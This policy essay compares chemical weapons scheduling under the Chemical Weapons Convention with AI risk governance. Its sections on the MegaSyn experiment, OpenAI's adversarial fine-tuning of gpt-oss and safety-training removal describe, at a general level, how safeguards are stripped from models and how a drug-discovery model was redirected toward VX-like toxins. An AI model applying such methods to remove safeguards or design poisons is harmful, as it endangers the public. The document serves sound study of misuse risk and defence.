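OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) contains four new entries. Two cover large families of Novichoks, and one covers a single Novichok. The fourth covers carbamates, a different class of poisons that the United States studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. All four are in part A, which grew from eight entries to twelve, while part B, which lists precursors, still has four.

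The member states therefore listed the agents but not their precursors. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) report in *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* that in March 2018, neither the schedules nor the Australia Group's export list covered the direct precursors of the Salisbury agent. The Australia Group soon added 24 Novichok precursors by their count, or 22 by Walker's in *Next Steps in Strengthening Controls Over Novichok Agents and Precursors* (2021). The group has only 42 countries and the European Union as participants, so it can change its list more easily than the Convention's members can change theirs.

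An export list does not replace a schedule, because it does not restrict a country that makes the precursors itself. The Convention treats sarin more strictly, putting both the agent and its precursor DF in Schedule 1. Costanzi and colleagues cite the Australia Group's handbook, according to which 17 of the 24 precursors have no significant commercial applications and are typically used in small amounts for research. Chemicals like these would be candidates for Schedule 1 under the test that separates DF from thiodiglycol, if they are used in the final stage of making the agent. In a statement to the 2021 Conference, Walker proposed that the Scientific Advisory Board study the precursors and that the extent of their legitimate uses determine their schedule.

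### Single chemicals or families

An entry in the schedules can name one chemical or describe a family of them. A family entry sets out a common core and the groups of atoms that may attach to it, and it covers every combination. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers more than two million relatives of the nerve agents sarin and soman, including many that nobody has made.

The new Novichok families are far larger. Kelle estimates their size from four positions on the molecule that can vary. Two of the positions have 880 options each, and the other two have 386,760 combinations between them, which multiplies out to about 300 billion possible chemicals. The estimate leaves out ring-shaped groups and salts, and Kelle finds no theoretical limit once they are included. Russia's proposal covered only seven chemicals from the same two families.

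Costanzi and colleagues favour listing families of chemicals because a weapons programme can see from a list of single chemicals which close substitutes are still available. They cite Syria, which declared 25 tons of a nerve agent precursor when it joined the Convention. A family entry in Schedule 2 covered this precursor, but the Australia Group had listed only a close relative. They suggest that Syria may have turned to the substitute because it had trouble buying the listed chemical. If so, the export controls restricted the listed chemical but left a usable substitute available.

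The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 tested the schedules again, less than three months after the new entries took effect. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of the Novichoks in two of the new entries but belonged to neither. One of those entries names a single chemical. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had urged member states to widen that entry to the chemical's whole family and to add another family that the schedules missed. Walker thinks the agent probably came from the missing family. If so, widening the entry would not have been enough, because states also have to know which families exist.

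This problem is worse for AI models, because anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model creates a new one that no list of named models would contain.

One drawback of family listing is that it catches harmless compounds. Critics of the joint proposal, including Russia, argued that some of the 300 billion chemicals might have fairly low toxicity, possibly including the proposal's own examples. The rules for Schedule 1 apply to these chemicals too, so a company that found an industrial use for one could not sell it for that use. This drawback looks small for the Novichoks, because the Scientific Advisory Board found no commercial sources or uses for any of the families it reviewed.

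Listing a broad family could do much more harm with precursors, which often have ordinary uses. Costanzi and colleagues accept that a family should not be so large that it includes chemicals that pose little security risk. The schedules partly address this with exemptions. The broadest precursor family in Schedule 2 exempts fonofos, a pesticide, and another family exempts two chemicals by name. However, an exemption protects only the uses that states know about when they write the entry, and adding an exemption later means going through Article XV again.

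Because that family in Schedule 2 is so broad, it already covered some of the Novichoks before 2018, although only under Schedule 2's lighter rules.

Enforcement is also harder with families. A customs officer usually sees a chemical's name or registry number on a shipping document, and a family entry may contain neither. Working out whether the chemical belongs to the family requires chemistry that most officers have never learned. The Australia Group listed its precursors one by one largely for this reason.

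Costanzi and colleagues built a prototype database that converts a chemical's name or number into a structure and checks it against several control lists within seconds. It cannot convert every name, and its interface was too complicated for general use. *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* (Alvira, 2022) noted that no single tool yet did everything non-chemists needed. Costanzi Research now offers a free web application for screening names against the lists, which should make screening easier, though customs services would still have to adopt it.

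### Weapons that are on no schedule

Using a Novichok in Salisbury was illegal even though the agent was unlisted, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used to harm people. The criterion has also applied to poisons that are still unlisted.

Chlorine is one of them, and secrecy cannot explain its absence. It seems to meet the guidelines for Schedule 3, since it has been used as a weapon and industry produces it in enormous quantities. Listing it would bring many ordinary chlorine producers under another set of declarations. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

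Epibatidine, a toxin first found in the skin of a South American frog, is a more recent case. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office says Russia "highly likely" used the toxin to poison Navalny, who died in 2024. The UK repeated the assessment at the Conference in November. Neither statement sets out the evidence, and Russia denies responsibility for his death.

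The schedules list two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but not epibatidine. Epibatidine is also unrelated to the Novichoks, so widening the Novichok families would not have covered it. But Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention includes toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", so epibatidine used to kill someone is a chemical weapon whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory.

The criterion prohibits such weapons but does little to help anyone find them. A state that makes an unlisted chemical does not have to declare it routinely as a scheduled chemical or count it towards the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals. The state may still have to declare a large plant under the separate rules for unscheduled organic chemicals, but not a small laboratory. It must also declare any unlisted agent it holds as a weapon, but a government planning a secret poisoning will not do that.

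Listing would not necessarily have exposed the Salisbury or Navalny plots, since an assassination requires only a tiny amount and the rules exempt small research laboratories. But listing can help investigators after an attack. After the 2019 changes, the OPCW added data on some of the newly listed chemicals to the database its laboratories use to identify samples.

Enforcing the criterion also depends on governments pursuing suspected violations. In October 2021, the UK and 44 other states used a formal procedure to ask Russia four questions about Navalny's 2020 poisoning. Kelle reports that Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. Fifty-five states repeated the request that November but did not demand an inspection. Kelle concludes that no list can be complete and recommends that member states reaffirm the criterion.

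The 2019 changes appear to be the only ones members have ever made to the schedules. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, mentions no new proposal, although a national statement could leave out one still under discussion. It welcomes a Council decision to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse biological toxins such as epibatidine, and it looks to the next review conference, in 2028, for substantial reform of verification.

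## The drug-discovery model that was turned to toxic molecules

Soviet chemists spent years developing the Novichoks. In 2021, a small American drug company told a conference in Switzerland that software it normally used to look for medicines had proposed 40,000 possible poisons in less than six hours. They included the Schedule 1 nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

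### The experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. The organisers of Spiez Convergence asked the company to speak about how somebody could misuse AI for drug discovery. Switzerland started this conference series in 2014 to follow scientific advances that might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test how their own product could be misused. They published the result in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that helps to run the conference.

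The product, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them by their predicted effects on the body. It normally rewards likely activity against a disease and penalises likely toxicity. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company reversed one function for the experiment so that the software rewarded toxicity. The researchers also steered the search towards compounds like VX. An amount of VX the size of a few grains of salt can kill a person.

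The run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American, and produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. VX was among them, although nobody had entered its exact structure. The researchers identified other known agents by comparing the results with public databases. The software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

The company had already used MegaSyn to look for Alzheimer's drugs that act on the same enzyme as VX. Urbina told the magazine that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". After the run, he and Ekins stopped without narrowing down the list or testing any of the molecules, because they wondered whether they had already gone too far.

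The published paper leaves out details that would help someone repeat the work. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more from it, although the authors had already censored it. He also asks whether the paper should have been published at all.

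### What the experiment did not show

Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. The predictions are uncertain because the molecules were unlike most of the pesticides, pollutants and drugs used to build the toxicity model, and such models tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar molecules. The best evidence that the search found dangerous molecules is that its results included VX and other agents whose effects are well known. Some of the new molecules would probably be highly toxic too, but this evidence doesn't identify which ones.

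The researchers did not check whether anyone could make the new molecules. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, notes that illicit production has historically required precursors, special equipment and a great deal of practical skill that chemists acquire by troubleshooting. The software supplied none of these. A weapon also has to survive storage and spread in a usable way, which a toxicity score does not measure.

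Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, made this criticism soon after publication. She told Scientific American that in past programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice, and she thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up a weapons programme. Both can be right, because generating candidates faster helps only a programme that can complete the later stages.

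Other critics questioned why anyone would want a new agent. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already had enough of them. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) cites Blum's published reply, "No chemical killer AI (yet)", which argues that traditional agents are easier to use than new ones are to work out, because ways of making them are known and partly published. Invernizzi, one of the original paper's four authors, also co-wrote this article, which suggests that at least one of the four accepted the more modest reading. The article still calls the result a wake-up call.

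The objection is strong for a small group. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* sorts possible misusers by their resources and puts Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, in the middle category. The cult chose an agent that armies had known for decades, and a similar group today would have little reason to choose differently. The objection is weaker for a government, which may want a poison that isn't on any schedule or in any laboratory's database. But a government could also build its own datasets and models, as the same article points out, so restrictions on commercial software would do least to stop governments, which have the most reason to want new agents.

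*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of cancer drug research, probably gives the fairest reading of the experiment. It showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-discovery model and how many candidates the search then produces. It did not show that the particular structures were toxic, but the concern about misuse does not depend on that.

The practical barriers may also weaken with time. According to the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, equipment, regulated materials and tacit skill currently limit the risk, but AI systems that are not restricted to one chemical task are progressively overcoming these limits. Tests of general-purpose models provide separate evidence on the question of skill.

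### What the researchers recommended

The 2022 paper called for better education and more control over access. For education, it recommended discussion at scientific conferences, statements of possible harm in funding applications and ethics training at universities, especially for computing students. It also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules without a medical purpose.

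To control access, they proposed waiting lists, which would let a company check users' credentials before admitting them, and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers send requests to software that stays on the company's computers. Scientific American quotes Ekins as suggesting that an API could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and that its owner could cap the number of molecules per user.

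In a second paper, in 2023, the same four researchers expanded the list to ten recommendations, which Ekins reproduces in his slides. They include keeping a person involved in the process and regulating software in industry and universities by limiting access to tools, knowledge and expertise. This goes further than the first paper, which relied mainly on voluntary measures. Ekins also worries that people hostile to science could use restrictions on AI to attack research more broadly.

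Education would have helped, because by their own account the researchers had never thought about misuse before the invitation arrived. The four made the same point in the title of a follow-up letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). But an ethics course will not deter someone who wants a poison. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that governing such threats requires attention to the social settings in which scientists work, as well as good intentions and better training.

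An API is a stronger measure, but it protects only the software behind it. According to the paper, MegaSyn is built on, and similar to, freely available open-source programs, so someone the company turned away could start from one of those. MegaSyn's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and sources, may therefore be small even though the experiment was alarming. But every company in a crowded market could use the same argument to excuse its product, and the products together would still make misuse easier.

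### How the model resembles a precursor

MegaSyn is the clearest AI counterpart of a chemical precursor. It has a lawful commercial use, which is to help drug companies discard toxic candidates before they pay to test them. Only a small change made it dangerous, and the Convention covers its output. Schedule 1 includes VX and a family of related chemicals, so it may already have covered some of the new molecules when the software proposed them. The general purpose criterion would cover the rest if anyone made them for use as poisons.

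The experiment is hard to classify as either adding an ability or removing safeguards. The company used MegaSyn's toxicity predictions to select for toxic molecules instead of against them. It did not train the model on nerve agents, which were absent from the training data, and there was no trained refusal to undo. Because the ordinary product needs those predictions, a developer has fewer ways to make the software safer. Filtering biological hazards out of a general model's training data has little effect on most of its users, but a drug-discovery model that cannot predict toxicity is worse at finding drugs.

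Unlike a list of structures, a precursor such as DF becomes part of the poison. A person with the list still has to choose a structure, find a way to make it, obtain the precursors and do the chemistry. Although the software was one step from producing a dangerous design, that design was many steps from a weapon, so by the Convention's measure of closeness it would rank well below both DF and thiodiglycol.

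One copy of a program can also produce any number of designs, so its owner never has to go back to a supplier. Iraq, by contrast, needed a new shipment of thiodiglycol for each new batch of mustard, which gave exporters repeated chances to notice what it was doing.

### How far the Convention covers software

Article II's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals, munitions and related equipment, so it does not include a program that designs molecules or a file of structures. The declaration rules apply to chemicals and the plants that handle them, so a company could keep all 40,000 designs without declaring anything.

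Article I covers more because it bans conduct. A state may not develop chemical weapons, and designing an agent in order to produce it is plausibly an early stage of development. A state also may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" anyone to do what the Convention forbids. This seems broad enough to include giving software or advice to a weapons programme. Article VII requires member states to impose the same prohibitions, backed by criminal penalties, on people under their jurisdiction.

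These bans depend on what somebody intends to do with the software. At a chemical plant, the type and quantity of chemicals help inspectors judge intent, but that test is of little use for software. A drug company and a poisoner could run the same program on the same kind of computer, and neither the file size nor the number of copies would distinguish them. Records of what each had asked the program to do might distinguish them, if somebody kept those records.

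### The OPCW's response

The OPCW's Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI for 2025, with 15 members from 14 countries. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, an index of the organisation's publications, dates the group's report to 3 March 2026. The report cites the 2022 experiment as evidence that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals.

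Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing declarations, training inspectors and hiring data scientists. The others include continued monitoring of AI and of automated laboratories, some of which run experiments for customers who never handle the chemicals. The group also recommends a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could use to recognise misuse.

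The recommendation most relevant to tools like MegaSyn is to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer software for planning how to make a chemical. The list would also cover companies that offer related computational tools, which would presumably include molecule generators. The OPCW would pay special attention to products that the public can use without an identity check, and would contact the companies to explain the risks and encourage them to govern their products actively.

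The group describes stronger measures but does not recommend requiring them. Vendors could verify a user's identity and purpose before granting access to advanced functions, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The group drew these ideas partly from work on biological design tools and says similar approaches "may be relevant" to chemistry. Tests before release would have to include modified versions of the model, because MegaSyn in its normal setting steered away from toxic molecules and might well have passed. User verification works only while the vendor controls access, and the report notes that people can install some open-source tools on their own machines.

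None of the 16 recommendations would put software or models on a schedule. The vendor list comes closest, but it would impose no duties, and it would prioritize products by how freely available they are rather than by their closeness to a weapon or their lawful use. The group states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI but could contribute to certification standards. States would presumably have to amend the Convention itself to schedule a model, because the quicker procedure applies to lists of chemicals.

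One recommendation could still affect the schedules. The group suggests that the OPCW use AI to look for new agents and for ways of making known agents from unlisted precursors. According to the report, this could reveal "blind spots" in verification. These searches would be much like the one in the 2022 experiment. The results could help member states list families of chemicals before anyone uses them, which they failed to do with the Novichoks. But the OPCW would have to protect the results as carefully as any weapons secret.

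*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif's presentation of the finished report, repeats the call for a vendor list and describes the group's analysis as "policy-neutral", leaving political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. The Scientific Advisory Board was due to receive the accounts of the group's meetings at its next session, from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). The OPCW can compile the list and approach vendors, but only governments could require vendors to check their customers.

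## Fine-tuning tests on open-weight models

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested MegaSyn for misuse only after a conference invited the company to speak on the subject. In 2025, OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Its researchers retrained a near-final version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still fell below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, so by this test gpt-oss was not one step from danger. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the researchers tried and what they compared the model with.

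### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker would alter the model first. They asked how dangerous a skilled, well-funded adversary could make gpt-oss, and whether the altered model would be more dangerous than those the adversary could already get.

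The researchers imagined an adversary who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but who cannot build a model of this quality from scratch. They acted as that adversary, using OpenAI's training methods, which few outsiders could match.

This was a demanding test, but its million-dollar budget is far more than most small groups could spend, so it did not measure what cheap fine-tuning can do. If the model stays below the threshold with that budget, it probably stays below it with a smaller one. If it had crossed the threshold, the test would not have shown how small a budget would have been enough.

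The researchers retrained the model in two ways, one to remove its safeguards and the other to add an ability. The first produced a version that almost never refused a request and did about as well as before on general tests. This kind of retraining costs far less than a million dollars because, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a small number of training examples can undo safety training. In the second, the researchers tried to raise the model's ability with specialist data and tools, including a web browser. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

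For biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. No test measures this directly, so the researchers used o3 as a point of comparison, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both fields. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

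### Results in biology

The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
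| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

On the long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused. The retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20 per cent. Most of the gain probably came from removing that safeguard, and the model must already have had much of the knowledge.

The retrained model, however, still did not match human experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address this weakness. Debugging is close to the practical skill that past weapons programmes lacked, so performance on it matters more than a high score on written questions.

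SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. These results are a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own. They put the model level with o3, which was below High, but they don't show how far below. OpenAI had treated a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only a month before it released gpt-oss.

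According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

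### Results in cybersecurity

The cyber tests were mostly puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The model's score on that set rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, and without hints every model failed on all five.

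A little more training on hacking puzzles changed so little here because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, and OpenAI had already trained it heavily in the general skills they required. Most failures came from weaknesses in those skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Even after the researchers had trained the model to solve the puzzles with a browser, browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time.

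The same model can therefore be closer to danger in one field than in another. In biology, much of what kept the model from being dangerous was its refusals, which anyone with the weights could remove. In cybersecurity, the model lacked a general ability that the adversary could not easily supply. Assigning the whole model to a single class would hide this difference.

An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before then.

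### What the test may have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary might do better. Their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and more elaborate scaffolding might have raised the scores. They also did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

The comparisons are noisy too. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some margins of error are several points wide. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but none of the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated its lead over them and understated OpenAI's case for release. Underestimating the adversary is more worrying because it makes the model look safer than it is.

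OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release. SecureBio's tests are a partial check on this conflict of interest, but OpenAI published only an outline of its training procedure to avoid helping attackers, which makes the result harder to repeat.

The results of even a perfect test would go out of date. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued that better algorithms, artificial training data and ways of sharing costs would keep making fine-tuning cheaper. Their main example was a small group planning a chemical attack. They thought the models of 2023 were of little use to such a group but that the next generation might be more useful. As fine-tuning gets cheaper, a released model can get closer to a threshold without being changed, whereas DF will always be about one step from sarin.

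Published tests of this kind still appear rare. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, treats them as necessary before an open-weight release. Its example of research that adapts open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse closely matches OpenAI's 2025 study.

### Removing the knowledge before training

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss safer in biology by filtering its training data, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. This seems to have had little effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without such a cut.

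O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Deep Ignorance* and tried to remove all text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Their paper appears to be the source of the tenfold figure for filtering in the Singapore Consensus. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, with the same design and 6.9 billion weights each but different training data.

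A keyword search flagged suspect documents. In one version, a small classifier then restored some of the harmless ones in the last phase of training. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main phase and 9.4 per cent from the last. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The team measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on this test, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

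The team then retrained the models on about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the filtered-out subjects. The filtered models resisted relearning this material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those protections, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

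The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, removing nearly a tenth of the documents may have effects that standard tests do not detect.

Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Their dataset and its accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. A filtered model is therefore further from danger than one that merely refuses.

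Filtering has a known weakness: a filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. The team tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well. A protection called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's handling of harmful material, made this harder. But no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text.

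O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This argument is fair for facts that are easy to look up and understand, but weaker when the user needs the model to explain a technical paper or apply it to a problem.

The models were also small, text-only and weaker than others of their size, so the result may not apply to much larger ones. Filtering seems to work better for removing precise facts than general habits or skills, and it has not reliably stopped models from writing abusive text. It would presumably do little to prevent hacking, which uses the same programming skill that ordinary customers want.

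### The marginal-risk argument

Even if a retrained model turns out to be useful to an attacker, its developer can argue that releasing it does little harm if an equally useful model is already free to download. Withholding the new model would leave the attacker no worse off, but it would hurt researchers who need the weights to study how models work, companies that want to run security tools on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect.

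On this view, a developer should judge a release by its marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers this risk minimal if a model "merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere". It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well behind them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) extends the argument to closed models. Researchers have removed safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, so restricting open weights solves only part of the problem. A company that hosts a model can at least inspect the training data its customers upload and close their accounts, but Chan and colleagues warn that filters on this data may be easy to get around.

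Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the marginal-risk argument. Beam is the company's first open-weight model and has about 501 billion weights. Reflection says its approach ensures that a release "does not introduce risk beyond what is already in the ecosystem". It rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The rating means that, compared with similar open-weight models, Beam does not materially help attackers over defenders or widen the range of threats.

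Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models on biology tests from SecureBio. The last column gives SecureBio's reference score for human experts.

| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
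| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |

Beam came first in one test, where only one point separated the top five models. On a test of weapons-related chemistry knowledge, it scored 62.4 per cent, while scores across all the models ranged from 58.6 to 78.2. In cybersecurity, it solved 9 of 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. Reflection accepts that better scaffolding could materially raise the cybersecurity scores.

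The company also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

One person scored 56, about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection treats this person as an outlier and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Ten people per group is too few to support that conclusion firmly. An average is also a poor guide to misuse, because one capable user may be enough to cause a disaster. The outlier may have done well for reasons unrelated to the model, but it would take a larger trial to find out.

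Together, the results make it plausible that Beam adds little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. But the biology scores are for models at their recommended settings, so they do not show how much more capable an adversary could make Beam with further training.

Test scores also leave out some of what makes one model more useful to an attacker than another. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run. Reflection advertises that Beam needs only a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models, which would also help an attacker on a small budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An open-weight model could therefore add to the total risk even if it had no new abilities.

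### The rising baseline

The main objection to the marginal-risk argument is that each release changes the baseline for judging the next one. Reflection's twelve comparison models include gpt-oss, which OpenAI had defended partly by comparing it with earlier open-weight models.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some test, a score of 70 would be dangerous, and developers regard a gain of three points as marginal. If each new release adds three points, the seventh scores 71 and crosses the threshold, although no developer added more than a marginal amount. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

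The Beam results show how a relative rating can miss a capability that all the models share. On the test of laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 models beat the expert reference, and the lowest score was 48.3 per cent. Because none stands out from the others, none looks like much of an added risk. These tests measure knowledge, and a high score doesn't mean that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. But if all 13 models could do that, comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

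Reflection's top rating for cyber offence, "Critical", has the same problem. It applies only if the model makes a decisive contribution that would have been impossible with an open model already released or with a poorly protected frontier model. If another developer had already released a model capable of a catastrophic cyberattack, an equally capable model would not seem to qualify as "Critical".

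How quickly the baseline rises depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues, relying on research from 2024, put the gap at six to twelve months, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus puts it at several months. ChatGPT Agent, the closed model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, came out in July 2025. With a gap of six to twelve months, open-weight models would have matched it between January and July 2026. This projection is rough because the gap in biology may differ from the gap in general ability. OpenAI had also applied the High label as a precaution. But Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

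The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tries to combine the two approaches by keeping fixed limits for unacceptable risks and asking developers to review periodically whether many small increases have added up. It also suggests that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. Full release is appropriate only if the risk from modified versions is also acceptable.

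For models in between, the framework recommends options such as staged release. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote it, released its GLM-5.3 model this way. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened wider access through its servers, and it released the weights only after the safety tests were finished.

One developer cannot stop the baseline from rising by holding back if its competitors keep releasing open weights. Companies selling thiodiglycol could have made the same excuse before the Australia Group agreed on a common list. A similar agreement on open weights would have to come early, because it could not restrict models that people had already downloaded.

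## How much scaffolding adds to a model

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss left open how far the model's scores might have risen with better scaffolding. The effect can be large, at least on puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning for AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of games with one kind of scaffolding and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

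### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player presses keys or clicks on squares, watches what changes and works out how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each game, and only games that at least two of them finished could go into the set.

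The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical human tester took by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is therefore not the percentage of games it solved.

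ARC Prize uses the word "harness" for the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The model's weights are the same with either harness.

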